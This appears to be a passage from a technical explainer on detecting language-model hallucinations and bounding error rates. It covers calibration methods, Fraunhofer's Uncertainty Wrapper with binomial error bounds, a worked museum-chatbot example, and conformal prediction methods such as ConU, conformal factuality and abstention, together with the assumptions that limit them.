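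By the first theorem, detecting hallucinations is possible exactly when the detector could also work out which world is real. Computer scientists have studied the problem of identifying the real world since the 1960s as "language identification in the limit", and it is unsolvable for most collections of worlds.

For example, suppose a town clock either strikes every day forever or stops for good after some unknown day. A language model claims that it strikes every day forever. The detector receives only true reports, such as "the clock struck on day 5".

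If the clock never stops, the detector must at some point accept the model's claim. Suppose it has seen reports up to day 100 by then. These reports are also consistent with a clock that stopped after day 100, so if only repeats of them follow, the detector must eventually reverse its verdict. If reports for day 101 and later days then arrive, it must eventually reverse again. An unlucky order of reports can cover every day and still keep the detector reversing forever, so it never settles on a verdict even though the clock never stops and the model is right.

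In the second theorem, the detector also receives false statements, labelled as false, which makes detection possible for every countable collection of worlds. As each false statement appears, the detector checks whether the model could produce it. If the clock stopped after day 100, the statement "the clock struck on day 101" eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector flags any model that could produce it.

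Both theorems leave out prompts and assume that every statement is either true or false, that the data contains no mistakes, and that time and computing power are unlimited. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because detection should be harder in practice. But they also weaken the positive result, which sets no limit on how many labelled falsehoods the detector needs, and the method in its proof recognises only falsehoods it has already seen.

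The theorems also concern whether a model ever hallucinates, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is true. They don't rule out useful detectors that make further assumptions, such as that false answers vary more than true ones. The practical lesson for engineers is to include labeled errors, especially confident ones, in the detector's training data, because encyclopedia articles provide examples of true statements but not of the model's mistakes.

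### Checking against outside sources

An outside source can expose a falsehood that every model repeats, if the source is right. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, Wikipedia text was a better check than more of GPT-3's own output. Zhou and colleagues describe SAFE, a 2024 system that automates such checks by splitting a long answer into claims and having a language model verify each one through web searches.

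The best check depends on the cause of the error:

| Cause | When a second model helps | Useful outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconception | It learned the correction | An original record or specialist work |
| Outdated fact | Its data is newer, or it searches the web | A recent, dated source |
| False passage in the prompt | It doesn't see the passage | A source independent of the passage |
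| Systematic slip in reasoning | It uses a different method | A calculator or a program |

The checking model should be given the source text, because otherwise it may rely on the same misconception as the first model. But the experiment with false passages shows that models also tend to follow a bad source. Einstein's school records would settle whether the story about his schooldays is true, but a search can return many pages that repeat it, and pages that copied it from one another are no better evidence than a single page.

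Outside checks work best for claims that someone has recorded reliably, such as a drug's approved dose or the text of a law. They don't help with a birthday that nobody has published, so the wrapper should withhold the model's answer even if it is the same every time.

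## How does a wrapper turn outside signals into a probability of error?

If a wrapper asks a question five times and one answer differs from the rest, the agreement is 0.8 and the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. The model may also have stated 95% confidence. None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is right. An engineer has to estimate that probability from the calibration set, which records how often earlier answers with similar signals were right.

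### Rescaling a single score

Suppose a calibration set contains 100 marked answers at each of three levels of agreement. The last three columns show the probability that an answer at each level is right, as estimated by three standard methods.

| Agreement | Right answers out of 100 | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48 | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 44% | 46% | 59% |
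| 1.0 | 85 | 85% | 85% | 75% |

Binning reports the share of right answers at each level. With only 100 answers per level, chance typically moves that share by about 5 percentage points, so the dip at 0.8 probably means nothing. Isotonic regression assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right, and averages neighbouring levels that break this rule. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

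$$q = \sigma(ap + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the raw score and $q$ the resulting probability. The engineer chooses $a$ and $b$ to bring $q$ as close as possible to the marks. Fitting two numbers takes little data, but the curve suits this example badly and underrates the answers with full agreement by 10 percentage points.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a stated probability, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by one adjustable positive constant, which is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-4.1's stated confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA. One possible reason for the smaller improvement is that temperature scaling can't move a score from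 above 50% to below it. If a model states 90% on questions that it gets right 40% of the time, the scaled score will still be above 50%.

In one set of results from *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of a model's token probabilities from 0.447 to 0.276. The AUROC stayed at 0.713 because the scaling didn't change the ranking of the answers.

### Learning which questions a model gets wrong

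A rescaled agreement score gives every unanimous answer the same probability, regardless of topic. This is a weakness because OLMo 2's consistency overstated its accuracy most on subjects missing from its training data. An outsider can't measure how well a commercial model's training data covers a topic, but can measure how often the model is wrong on that topic.

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a calibrator called APRICOT. It groups questions with similar meanings and calculates the share that the target model answered correctly in each group. A small language model, DeBERTaV3, then learns to predict this share from the text of a question and the target model's answer. If the target model got 14 out of 20 similar questions right, the calibrator learns to output 70% for each of them.

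Ulmer and colleagues trained APRICOT on about 12,000 questions from each of two datasets. These are the results with GPT-3.5 as the target model:

| Confidence score | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, CoQA | Calibration error, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Stated percentage | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| APRICOT | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

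APRICOT ranked answers best on both datasets, although the stated percentage was better calibrated on TriviaQA. The calibrator also did fairly well when it saw only the question, so it partly learns which kinds of question GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong. Its training targets encourage this, because all answers in a group share the same target, whether right or wrong. But training it on the individual marks instead, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, lowered the AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.65.

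Mbacke and colleagues also use the model's record on similar questions, but combine it with the signals from earlier sections. They divide the marked questions into a reference set and a training set. For each new question, the wrapper finds the 20 most similar questions in the reference set and records how similar each one is and whether the model answered it correctly. A simple classifier, fitted on the training set, combines this record with the model's stated confidence and several measures of agreement among 20 extra answers. It then estimates the probability that the answer is right.

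The table gives AUROCs for GPT-4.1. In the last column, the wrapper doesn't use the 20 extra answers, so it needs only one answer and a stated confidence.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Best measure of agreement | All signals combined | Combined, without extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
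| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.667 |

The full combination had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 tests on three sizes of GPT-4.1, and its calibration error never exceeded 0.040. The record on similar questions seems to improve the ranking only a little, since without the extra answers the combination beat stated confidence by an average of about 0.015 across the 12 tests. Most of the gain on SimpleQA came from agreement, which requires more calls to the model.

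APRICOT did no better than chance in these tests, with AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.54. Mbacke and colleagues used its default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably help. With GPT-4.1 on SciQ, its calibration error was 0.966, which is possible only if nearly all its scores were at the wrong end of the scale. That looks like a failed training run, so the result is weak evidence of how a properly tuned APRICOT would perform.

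Both methods need thousands of marked answers. Mbacke and colleagues used between 4,326 and 10,000 questions per dataset and fitted a separate classifier to each. Ulmer and colleagues warn that their calibrator may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. An estimate based on the record on similar questions may also fail when the nearest ones aren't very similar.

### The Uncertainty Wrapper

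A learned calibrator gives a best estimate, which may be too optimistic for a particular kind of case. In safety engineering, people often want a limit that the error rate is unlikely to exceed. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a framework that provides one. It works with any model learned from data, and their example was a system that recognises traffic signs. (The standards bodies ISO and IEC have also taken up uncertainty in AI systems, in a technical specification numbered TS 25223.)

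The framework defines uncertainty as the probability that a model's output is wrong, and separates three sources of it:

- **Model fit:** the model makes some mistakes even under good conditions.
- **Data quality:** rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes a particular input harder to classify.
- **Scope compliance:** someone may be using the model where its developers never meant it to work, such as a system for German signs in another country.

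Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how to build the wrapper:

1. Engineers choose quality factors, which are observable conditions that could affect errors, such as rain or the distance to a pedestrian.
2. An algorithm uses marked cases to build a decision tree. The tree asks a series of questions about the factors and sorts the cases into groups, called leaves, with different error rates.
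3. The engineers run a second set of marked cases through the tree and count the errors in each leaf.
4. From each count they calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error rate, at a confidence level they have chosen.
5. A separate scope model estimates the probability that a new case lies outside the intended use, for example from the car's GPS position.

The algorithm looks for splits that separate errors well, and some of those splits will look good only by chance, so the second set of cases is needed for an unbiased count of errors.

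People can read the tree and check whether its questions make sense, but its boundaries are abrupt. A pedestrian 14.9 metres away may fall into a different leaf from one at 15.1 metres and get a very different probability of error. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth these jumps. All five worked, but the results were harder to interpret and took longer to compute than a single tree.

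### Calculating the bound

Suppose a leaf contains $n$ marked cases and no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a model with an error rate of $u$ gets $n$ independent cases right with probability $(1-u)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 59 cases this gives 4.95%, and for 300 cases 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates the bound. Higher confidence requires more data for the same bound. At 99.9% confidence, 200 cases without an error give a bound of 3.4%.

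If the leaf contains $k$ errors, the bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Three errors in 100 cases, an observed rate of 3%, give a bound of 7.6%.

The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 20 leaves, each with a 95% bound, about one bound could be too low, which is a reason to choose a stricter level. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

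The last step combines the leaf's bound, $u_{\text{leaf}}$, with the probability $u_{\text{scope}}$ that the case is out of scope. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended use, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that the model is always wrong there. An answer can then be right only if the case is in scope and the model doesn't err, which gives a total uncertainty of

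$$u = 1 - (1 - u_{\text{leaf}})(1 - u_{\text{scope}}).$$

If the leaf bound is 5% and the chance of being out of scope is 10%, the total probability of error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%.

The error counts come entirely from marked cases of the intended use. They can be calculated without seeing the model's training data, which makes the framework attractive for a closed commercial model. If poor training data makes the model unreliable on some kind of case, the errors will appear in the count even if nobody knows their cause.

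The scope estimate is more difficult. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a version that compares batches of 50 new images with the model's training images, using values from one of the model's internal layers. It separated traffic signs from photographs of house numbers, with ten batches of signs scoring between 0 and 0.11 and ten batches of house numbers between 0.88 and 1. But an API user has access to neither the training data nor the internal layer, and would have to compare new cases with the calibration set instead.

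### Tests on traffic signs and blood cells

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested the framework on series of ten images taken as a car approaches a sign. They added realistic rain, haze, dirt and other defects to the images. The recognition model misread 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote of its readings of all the images so far reduced the error to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

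The decision tree also used factors that describe the series, including the share of images whose prediction matched the majority and the number of different signs the model had named. The best leaf had an error bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence and covered 65.9% of the cases. The Brier score improved from 0.0498 with voting alone to 0.0356 with the new factors.

These factors closely resemble agreement among repeated answers from a language model. For comparison, Groß and colleagues also multiplied the error probabilities of the images in a series, which assumes that the errors are independent. Under that assumption, two images that each have an 8% chance of error have only a 0.64% chance of both being wrong. The results were heavily overconfident, because dirt on a lens affects every image in the series. Similarly, five identical answers from a language model about Einstein's schooldays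 aren't five independent pieces of evidence. The tree avoids the multiplication by counting how often the majority was wrong at each level of agreement.

The 99.9% confidence level deserves some caution because many of the cases in a leaf were versions of the same sign. The calibration images came from 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways. The bounds were not overconfident on the test images, but those came from the same benchmark and were altered in the same way.

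In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied wrappers to blood samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements each. The measurements came from flow cytometry, in which a machine shines lasers on cells one at a time and measures the light they give off, which helps to identify each cell's type. Small neural networks identified four types of cell, and a wrapper around each network estimated the chance of error for every cell. Adding up these chances gave a lower and an upper limit for the share of each type in the sample.

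The extra quality factors helped most with natural killer cells, which the networks identified least accurately. For these cells, the Brier score fell from 0.00511 with the simplest wrapper to 0.00429 with the best one. The ranges also tended to be wider for samples where the network's count was visibly wrong, so a doctor could use them to decide which samples to check by hand.

In some samples, however, the range was too narrow to include the true share, even though Jöckel and colleagues had set the confidence level at 99%. They suspect the cells in a sample are not independent. The calibration set contained almost 2.3 million measurements from only 33 donors. If an unusual blood sample can mislead the network about many cells at once, the number of donors matters more than the number of cells. Even if the network had made no such mistake on any of the 33 samples, the upper bound on its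 frequency would still be 13% at 99% confidence.

Neither experiment included a scope model, because all the cases were within the intended use. The experiments therefore tested the decision tree and its bounds, but not the rule for combining them with scope.

### The Dirichlet wrapper

Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, also put a wrapper around a closed model, but with a different design. Theirs is for classifiers that return a probability for each class, such as 70% positive and 30% negative for a product review. The wrapper treats these probabilities, $y$, as the centre of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities:

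$$\hat y \sim \text{Dir}(\beta y).$$

A larger $\beta$ narrows the spread. For the 70% in the example, the standard deviation is about 19 percentage points when $\beta$ is 5 and 10 points when it is 20. A small neural network sets $\beta$ from the text of the review, after training on marked reviews from the field where the classifier will be used. The wrapper then draws several sets of probabilities, averages them and calculates the entropy of the average.

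Mena and colleagues trained classifiers on one kind of review and applied them to another, then rejected the most uncertain 10% of the results.

| Classifier trained on | Applied to | Accuracy on all reviews | Accuracy after rejecting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Film reviews | 77.1% | 82.4% |
| Film reviews | Yelp reviews | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Electronics | Music | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| Music | Electronics | 79.9% | 83.3% |

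The wrapper identified errors better than the entropy of the classifier's original probabilities, $y$, but the reason isn't clear. As the wrapper draws more sets of probabilities, their average approaches $y$, whatever $\beta$ is. With enough draws, the entropy of the average should be the same as the entropy of $y$, so the wrapper's advantage seems to depend on having few draws.

The method doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot. It needs a fixed list of classes with a probability for each, which models that return only text don't provide. The entropy it produces is also a raw score that an engineer would have to calibrate to get a probability of error.

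### A sketch for a chatbot

None of the Fraunhofer papers described here applies the Uncertainty Wrapper to a language model. According to Jöckel and colleagues, all published uses before theirs were automotive and mostly involved images. The following example is therefore a sketch with invented numbers.

Suppose a county museum wants a chatbot to answer visitors' factual questions about history, and its staff will accept an error rate of at most 5%. The wrapper could observe these factors:

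- **Topic:** whether the question is about national history, local history or the museum's own collection. This partly makes up for not knowing the model's topic coverage.
- **Date:** the period the question is about, and whether it falls after the model's training cutoff.
- **Length:** a long question may require several facts at once.
- **Agreement:** how many of five separate answers have the same meaning.

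The engineers don't have to know in advance which factors matter, because the algorithm uses only those that help separate right answers from wrong ones. Here, it splits the answers by agreement and then by topic. The staff mark 520 new answers, and the engineers calculate the bounds at 95% confidence.

| Leaf | Marked answers | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree, national history | 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
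| All five agree, local history | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% |
| All five agree, museum's collection | 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| Answers differ | 100 | 50 | 50% | 59% |

Only the first leaf meets the museum's limit. The second has equally high agreement, but the model repeats more false answers about local history, perhaps because its training data covered the county poorly. The third has no errors but too few cases to show that its error rate is low enough. It would just qualify with 59 correct answers and no errors. The Fraunhofer engineers merged leaves this small with their neighbours, requiring at least 200 cases per leaf for traffic signs and 50 or 200 for blood cells.

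The tree does not identify individual confident errors. The three wrong answers in the first leaf get the same 2.6% as the 297 right ones, and a popular misconception about a king would probably be one of those three. To separate these errors from the right answers, the engineers need another factor, such as whether a second model agrees.

### Who marks the answers?

The benchmark in the traffic sign experiment already included the correct label for every image, but a museum has to produce its own labels. If each answer took two minutes to mark, the time Illingworth needs to ask for a source, 520 answers would take about 17 hours. Marking the separate set used to build the tree could take as long again. Answers about local history would probably take longer, because someone has to search an archive.

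The staff also need a rule for answers that are partly right and for questions with several defensible answers. A marker who trusts fluent text will miss some errors, which makes the bound too low. If the staff had overlooked three wrong answers in the first leaf, its bound should be 3.9% instead of 2.6%. Two people marking the same answers independently would help to find such mistakes. A language model could mark the answers much faster, but without a source to consult, it may approve errors it shares with the chatbot.

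The questions should be a random sample of what visitors ask. If staff write the questions, they may choose subjects they know well and leave out the confused or badly worded questions that cause errors. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute, partly because the model may have trained on them. Forty claims from one long answer also provide less evidence than forty separate answers, because the claims are not independent.

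### What is in scope?

It is harder to check whether a question is within scope than whether a car is in Germany, because a visitor can type anything. The museum could begin with rules that accept only questions in English about history before a certain year, with one factual answer and no attached document. The wrapper would refuse requests to value a painting or give medical advice, whatever their agreement score.

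For questions that are hard to classify by rule, the staff could label a sample of past questions as in or out of scope and train a classifier to estimate $u_{\text{scope}}$. An obvious input would be the similarity between a new question and the nearest calibration questions, which Mbacke and colleagues already calculate. The classifier would need other inputs too, because "Who was mayor in 1926?" and "Who is mayor now?" are close in wording, but a model without web search may have no way to know the second answer.

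Even a 4% chance of being out of scope can change the decision. For a question in the first leaf, it raises the total uncertainty to 1 − 0.974 × 0.96, or 6.5%, which is above the museum's limit. The 95% confidence level doesn't apply to this total unless the engineers also calculate an upper bound for the 4%, using marked examples of their own.

The bounds also apply only to the version of the chatbot that produced the marked answers. When the provider replaces the model, or the museum turns on web search, the staff can reuse the questions and their notes on the correct answers, but they have to collect and mark new answers. If the provider changes the model without notice, the museum will have bounds for a system it no longer uses. Asking a few dozen of the old questions every week would reveal only a large change.

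## What can be guaranteed without seeing the training data?

The museum's engineers measured the chatbot's error rate in each leaf and calculated an upper bound on it. With conformal prediction, the engineer first chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and the wrapper adjusts its output to meet it, for example by showing several possible answers instead of one.

### A threshold from ranked scores

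Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard method. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and gives each option a probability. With an error allowance of $\alpha$, the engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers.
2. Give each question a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it put on the right option.
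3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, calculate the same score for every option and keep those at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% error allowance, the threshold is the 90th smallest score ((99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90). If that score is 0.85, the wrapper keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. It might keep one option for an easy question and three for a hard one.

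The set of kept options then contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%:

$$P(\text{right answer in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

To see why, we can imagine adding the score of the new question's right answer to the other 99. Nobody knows this score, but if all 100 questions come from the same source in no particular order, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it can't exceed the threshold.

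The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or what its developers trained it on. It requires only that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) states that exchangeability is the only assumption and is weaker than independence.

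The guarantee holds even if the scores are random numbers, but the sets are then too large to be useful. A 1% error allowance requires at least 99 calibration questions. With exactly 99, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and with fewer, the wrapper has to keep every option.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true coverage, meaning the share of future questions whose set contains the right answer, follows a known distribution:

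$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

With 99 questions, the standard deviation of coverage is 3 percentage points, so an unlucky engineer could easily end up with 85%. With 1,000 questions, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

### Sets of possible answers

A chatbot has no fixed list of options, and nobody can score every sentence it might write. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, use a sample of the model's own answers as the list. Their method needs only text. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and scores each one with

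$$U = 1 - \frac{F}{2} - \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k F_k,$$

where $F$ is the share of samples with the same meaning as this answer, $K$ is the number of different meanings, $F_k$ is the share with meaning $k$, and $S_k$ is the answer's similarity to that meaning.

If ten answers split six, three and one among three meanings, and the similarity between different meanings is counted as zero, the meanings score 0.60, 0.80 and 0.93. If the threshold from the calibration set is 0.85, the user sees the first two meanings because their scores are below it.

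With a 10% error allowance, coverage was between 90.2% and 100% for all seven models on all four datasets. The average set size ranged from 1.03 answers (Llama 3 70B on trivia questions) to 4.28 (Llama 2 7B on medical exam questions). For GPT-3.5, the only commercial model tested, it was between 2.0 and 2.5. The user therefore often has to choose between answers. Choosing the one with the lowest score raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points over the model's usual answer.

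The guarantee holds only if at least one of the sampled answers is right. Wang and colleagues require this of every calibration question and assume it for new ones. If the model samples no right answer for 20% of users' questions, a 90% coverage guarantee drops to 72% over all questions (0.8 × 0.9). They argue that a new question will almost always meet the condition if all the calibration questions did, but this follows only if new questions are selected the same way, which requires knowing the right answers. They acknowledge that real applications still need a way to check whether the model has sampled a right answer.

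The guarantee therefore doesn't cover confident errors. If all ten answers state that Einstein failed mathematics, their score is 0, the lowest possible, and the user sees a set containing only that false answer.

### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method for longer texts that deletes claims until the rest meet a target. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. The method then samples five more answers and counts how many of them contain each claim. It deletes the claims with low counts, and GPT-4 combines the remaining claims into a new text.

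The calibration set determines how high the count must be. Suppose an answer has five claims, with counts of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a count of 2 is false. The wrapper has to require a count of at least 3 to remove the false claim, which also removes the true claim with a count of 1. The engineer finds this minimum for each of 99 marked answers and uses the 90th smallest of these minimums for new answers.

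The guarantee is a probability of at least 90% that all the claims left in a new answer are right. The table shows roughly how much was lost to meet this guarantee with GPT-4.

| Task | Fully correct answers before | Fully correct answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Real Google searches | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

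In one example, a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the description of his career. An answer that listed four people named John Estes kept only the blues musician.

Each dataset had 50 marked answers, which Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The share of fully correct answers matched the target on average but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

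Confident errors limit which targets are practical. Suppose 10 of the 99 calibration answers contain a falsehood that all five other samples repeat. Those falsehoods have the highest possible count, so the wrapper can guarantee 90% only by deleting everything. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties between counts with GPT-4's stated confidence, which helps only if that confidence is lower for the falsehoods than for true claims with the same count.

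*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtering out claims makes many responses incomplete or unhelpful, and that using a language model to repair them can bring back false claims. The guarantee assumes that the rewriting step neither adds nor removes any claims. A wrapper can avoid this risk by showing the remaining claims as a list.

An empty answer counts as correct under this guarantee. If the filter empties 60 out of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim, the filter has met the 90% target even though a quarter of the non-empty answers contain an error.

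### Abstaining at a chosen error rate

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) controls the error rate among the answers that the user receives. For each possible threshold on an uncertainty score, it counts the calibration answers it would accept and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the error rate. It picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit $\alpha$.

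The engineer also chooses $\delta$, the acceptable chance that calibration goes wrong. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{no threshold, or error rate among accepted answers} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This guarantee is stronger than the earlier ones in one respect, because it applies to the particular threshold the engineer gets, except in a share $\delta$ of calibrations. The 90% in conformal prediction is only an average over calibration sets. But the proof of this stronger guarantee also assumes more, namely that the cases are independent.

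The next table gives results for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, using the more precise of two ways to calculate the bound. The last column shows how many of the 100 random splits had no threshold that qualified at the 5% limit.

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Answered at a 10% limit | Answered at a 5% limit | Failed calibrations at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% | 0 |
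| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 83% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 57% | 30% | 99 |

Llama and Qwen2.5 7B have similar error rates, but Llama can answer almost twice as many questions at the 5% limit, probably because semantic entropy better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee still holds when the score is poor, but the model can answer fewer questions.

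For Vicuna 7B, only one of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and 5.7% of the accepted test answers were wrong, which is above the limit. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the 99 splits without a threshold count as successes. But it should worry anyone who obtains a threshold after many failed attempts, because the calibration set that produced it may have succeeded by chance.

### An average over topics

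All these guarantees hold only on average over questions. They don't ensure that a particular answer is right, or that answers on a particular topic are right 90% of the time.

| Topic | Questions | Sets with the right answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National history | 950 | 875 | 92% |
| Local history | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90% guarantee holds on average over all questions, but when a visitor asks about local history, the set contains the right answer only about half the time. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%.

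A guarantee for each individual case would require

$$P(\text{right answer in the set} \mid \text{this question}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every possible question. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this is impossible to achieve in general. Roughly, the calibration set may contain no other case like the one in front of the user, so it gives no evidence about that case.

The engineer can provide a guarantee for each topic by calculating a separate threshold for each one. For local history, the wrapper would then show more candidates, delete more claims or abstain more often. Each threshold needs its own calibration set. If only 5% of questions are about local history, the museum needs to collect about 1,980 questions to get 99 on that topic. It could set a 90% threshold with nine local history questions, but there would be a 13% chance that the true coverage was below 80%.

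The engineer also has to know which group a question belongs to, and the name of a topic is only a rough guide. Even within local history, the model may answer questions about one town far more accurately than questions about another.

### What breaks the guarantee, and what repairs cost

The guarantee concerns whatever the markers counted as right, so it depends on careful marking, which no statistical correction can replace. If they mistakenly mark 5 out of 100 cases as covered, 90% coverage on paper may be only 85% in reality. Wang and colleagues used a program that counts an answer as right if it is similar enough to the reference answer, as did Dong and Shinnou. Such a program could miss a wrong date in an otherwise identical sentence. Mohri and Hashimoto marked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by crowd-workers. Their marks also reflect their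 choices to accept subjective claims and reject unverifiable ones.

Calibration questions and future questions stop being exchangeable when people start asking about different things. Suppose local schools set a history project, and the share of questions about local history rises from 5% to 30%. If coverage within each topic stays the same, overall coverage falls from 90% to 79%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies claim filtering in systems that look up documents, lists question phrasing and deliberate manipulation as other possible sources of shift. Contamination also breaks exchangeability, because the model has seen the calibration questions in training but not the new ones.

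If the engineer knows how the mix of questions has changed, they can correct for it by weighting the calibration cases. In the school example, each local-history case gets a weight of 6, because that topic is now six times as common, and each national-history case gets about 0.74. The engineer then sets the threshold from the weighted ranking. Weighting makes the threshold less precise. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to only about 430 ordinary ones. The correction also assumes that the model answers each kind of question as well as before. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for language models whose calibration and test questions come from different domains.

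Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error allowance after every case, tightening it after an error and loosening it slightly after a success. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even if the questions change. But the wrapper needs feedback on whether each output was right. That is practical for weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day, but a museum would have to check every answer.

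**Silent model updates.** The scores in the calibration set come from one model with one group of settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, changing only the temperature or the quantization (storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory). These changes could alter the distribution of scores even though the questions came from the same source, and tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated reliability.

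An API user can't see the quantization and may not be told when it changes. If such small adjustments can invalidate a threshold, so could replacing the whole model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* also lists a change in the program that splits answers into claims. Weighting the questions doesn't help here, because the change is in the answers.

As with the museum's error bounds, the reliable fix is to mark new answers to the old questions. At two minutes each, this takes about 3.3 hours for 99 answers and 33 hours for 1,000. A user needs to do this less often with a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one.

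Repeated tuning raises the chance of passing the test by luck. An engineer who isn't satisfied with the first threshold may try another prompt or uncertainty score and recalculate. Suppose every version has a true error rate just above the limit and a 5% chance of passing. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%. Attempts on the same calibration set are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but choosing the best result still favours lucky ones.

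Dong and Shinnou's theorem deals with this by requiring the engineer to fix a list of $K$ thresholds in advance and test each one at the stricter level $\delta/K$. With a 5% error limit and $\delta$ at 5%, a threshold tested alone qualifies if it accepts 59 calibration answers without an error. If the list has 100 thresholds, a threshold must accept 149 without an error.

Their experiments don't follow this rule. They test every score in the calibration set at the full $\delta$, and justify this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. Fixed-order testing normally requires stopping at the first threshold that fails, but their algorithm continues and keeps the last one that passes. The observed error rates mostly stayed below the limit, so this may do little harm in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it. A simpler precaution is to do all the tuning on one set of marked answers and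 calculate the final threshold once on another, though this requires marking more answers.

### Conformal prediction and the Uncertainty Wrapper

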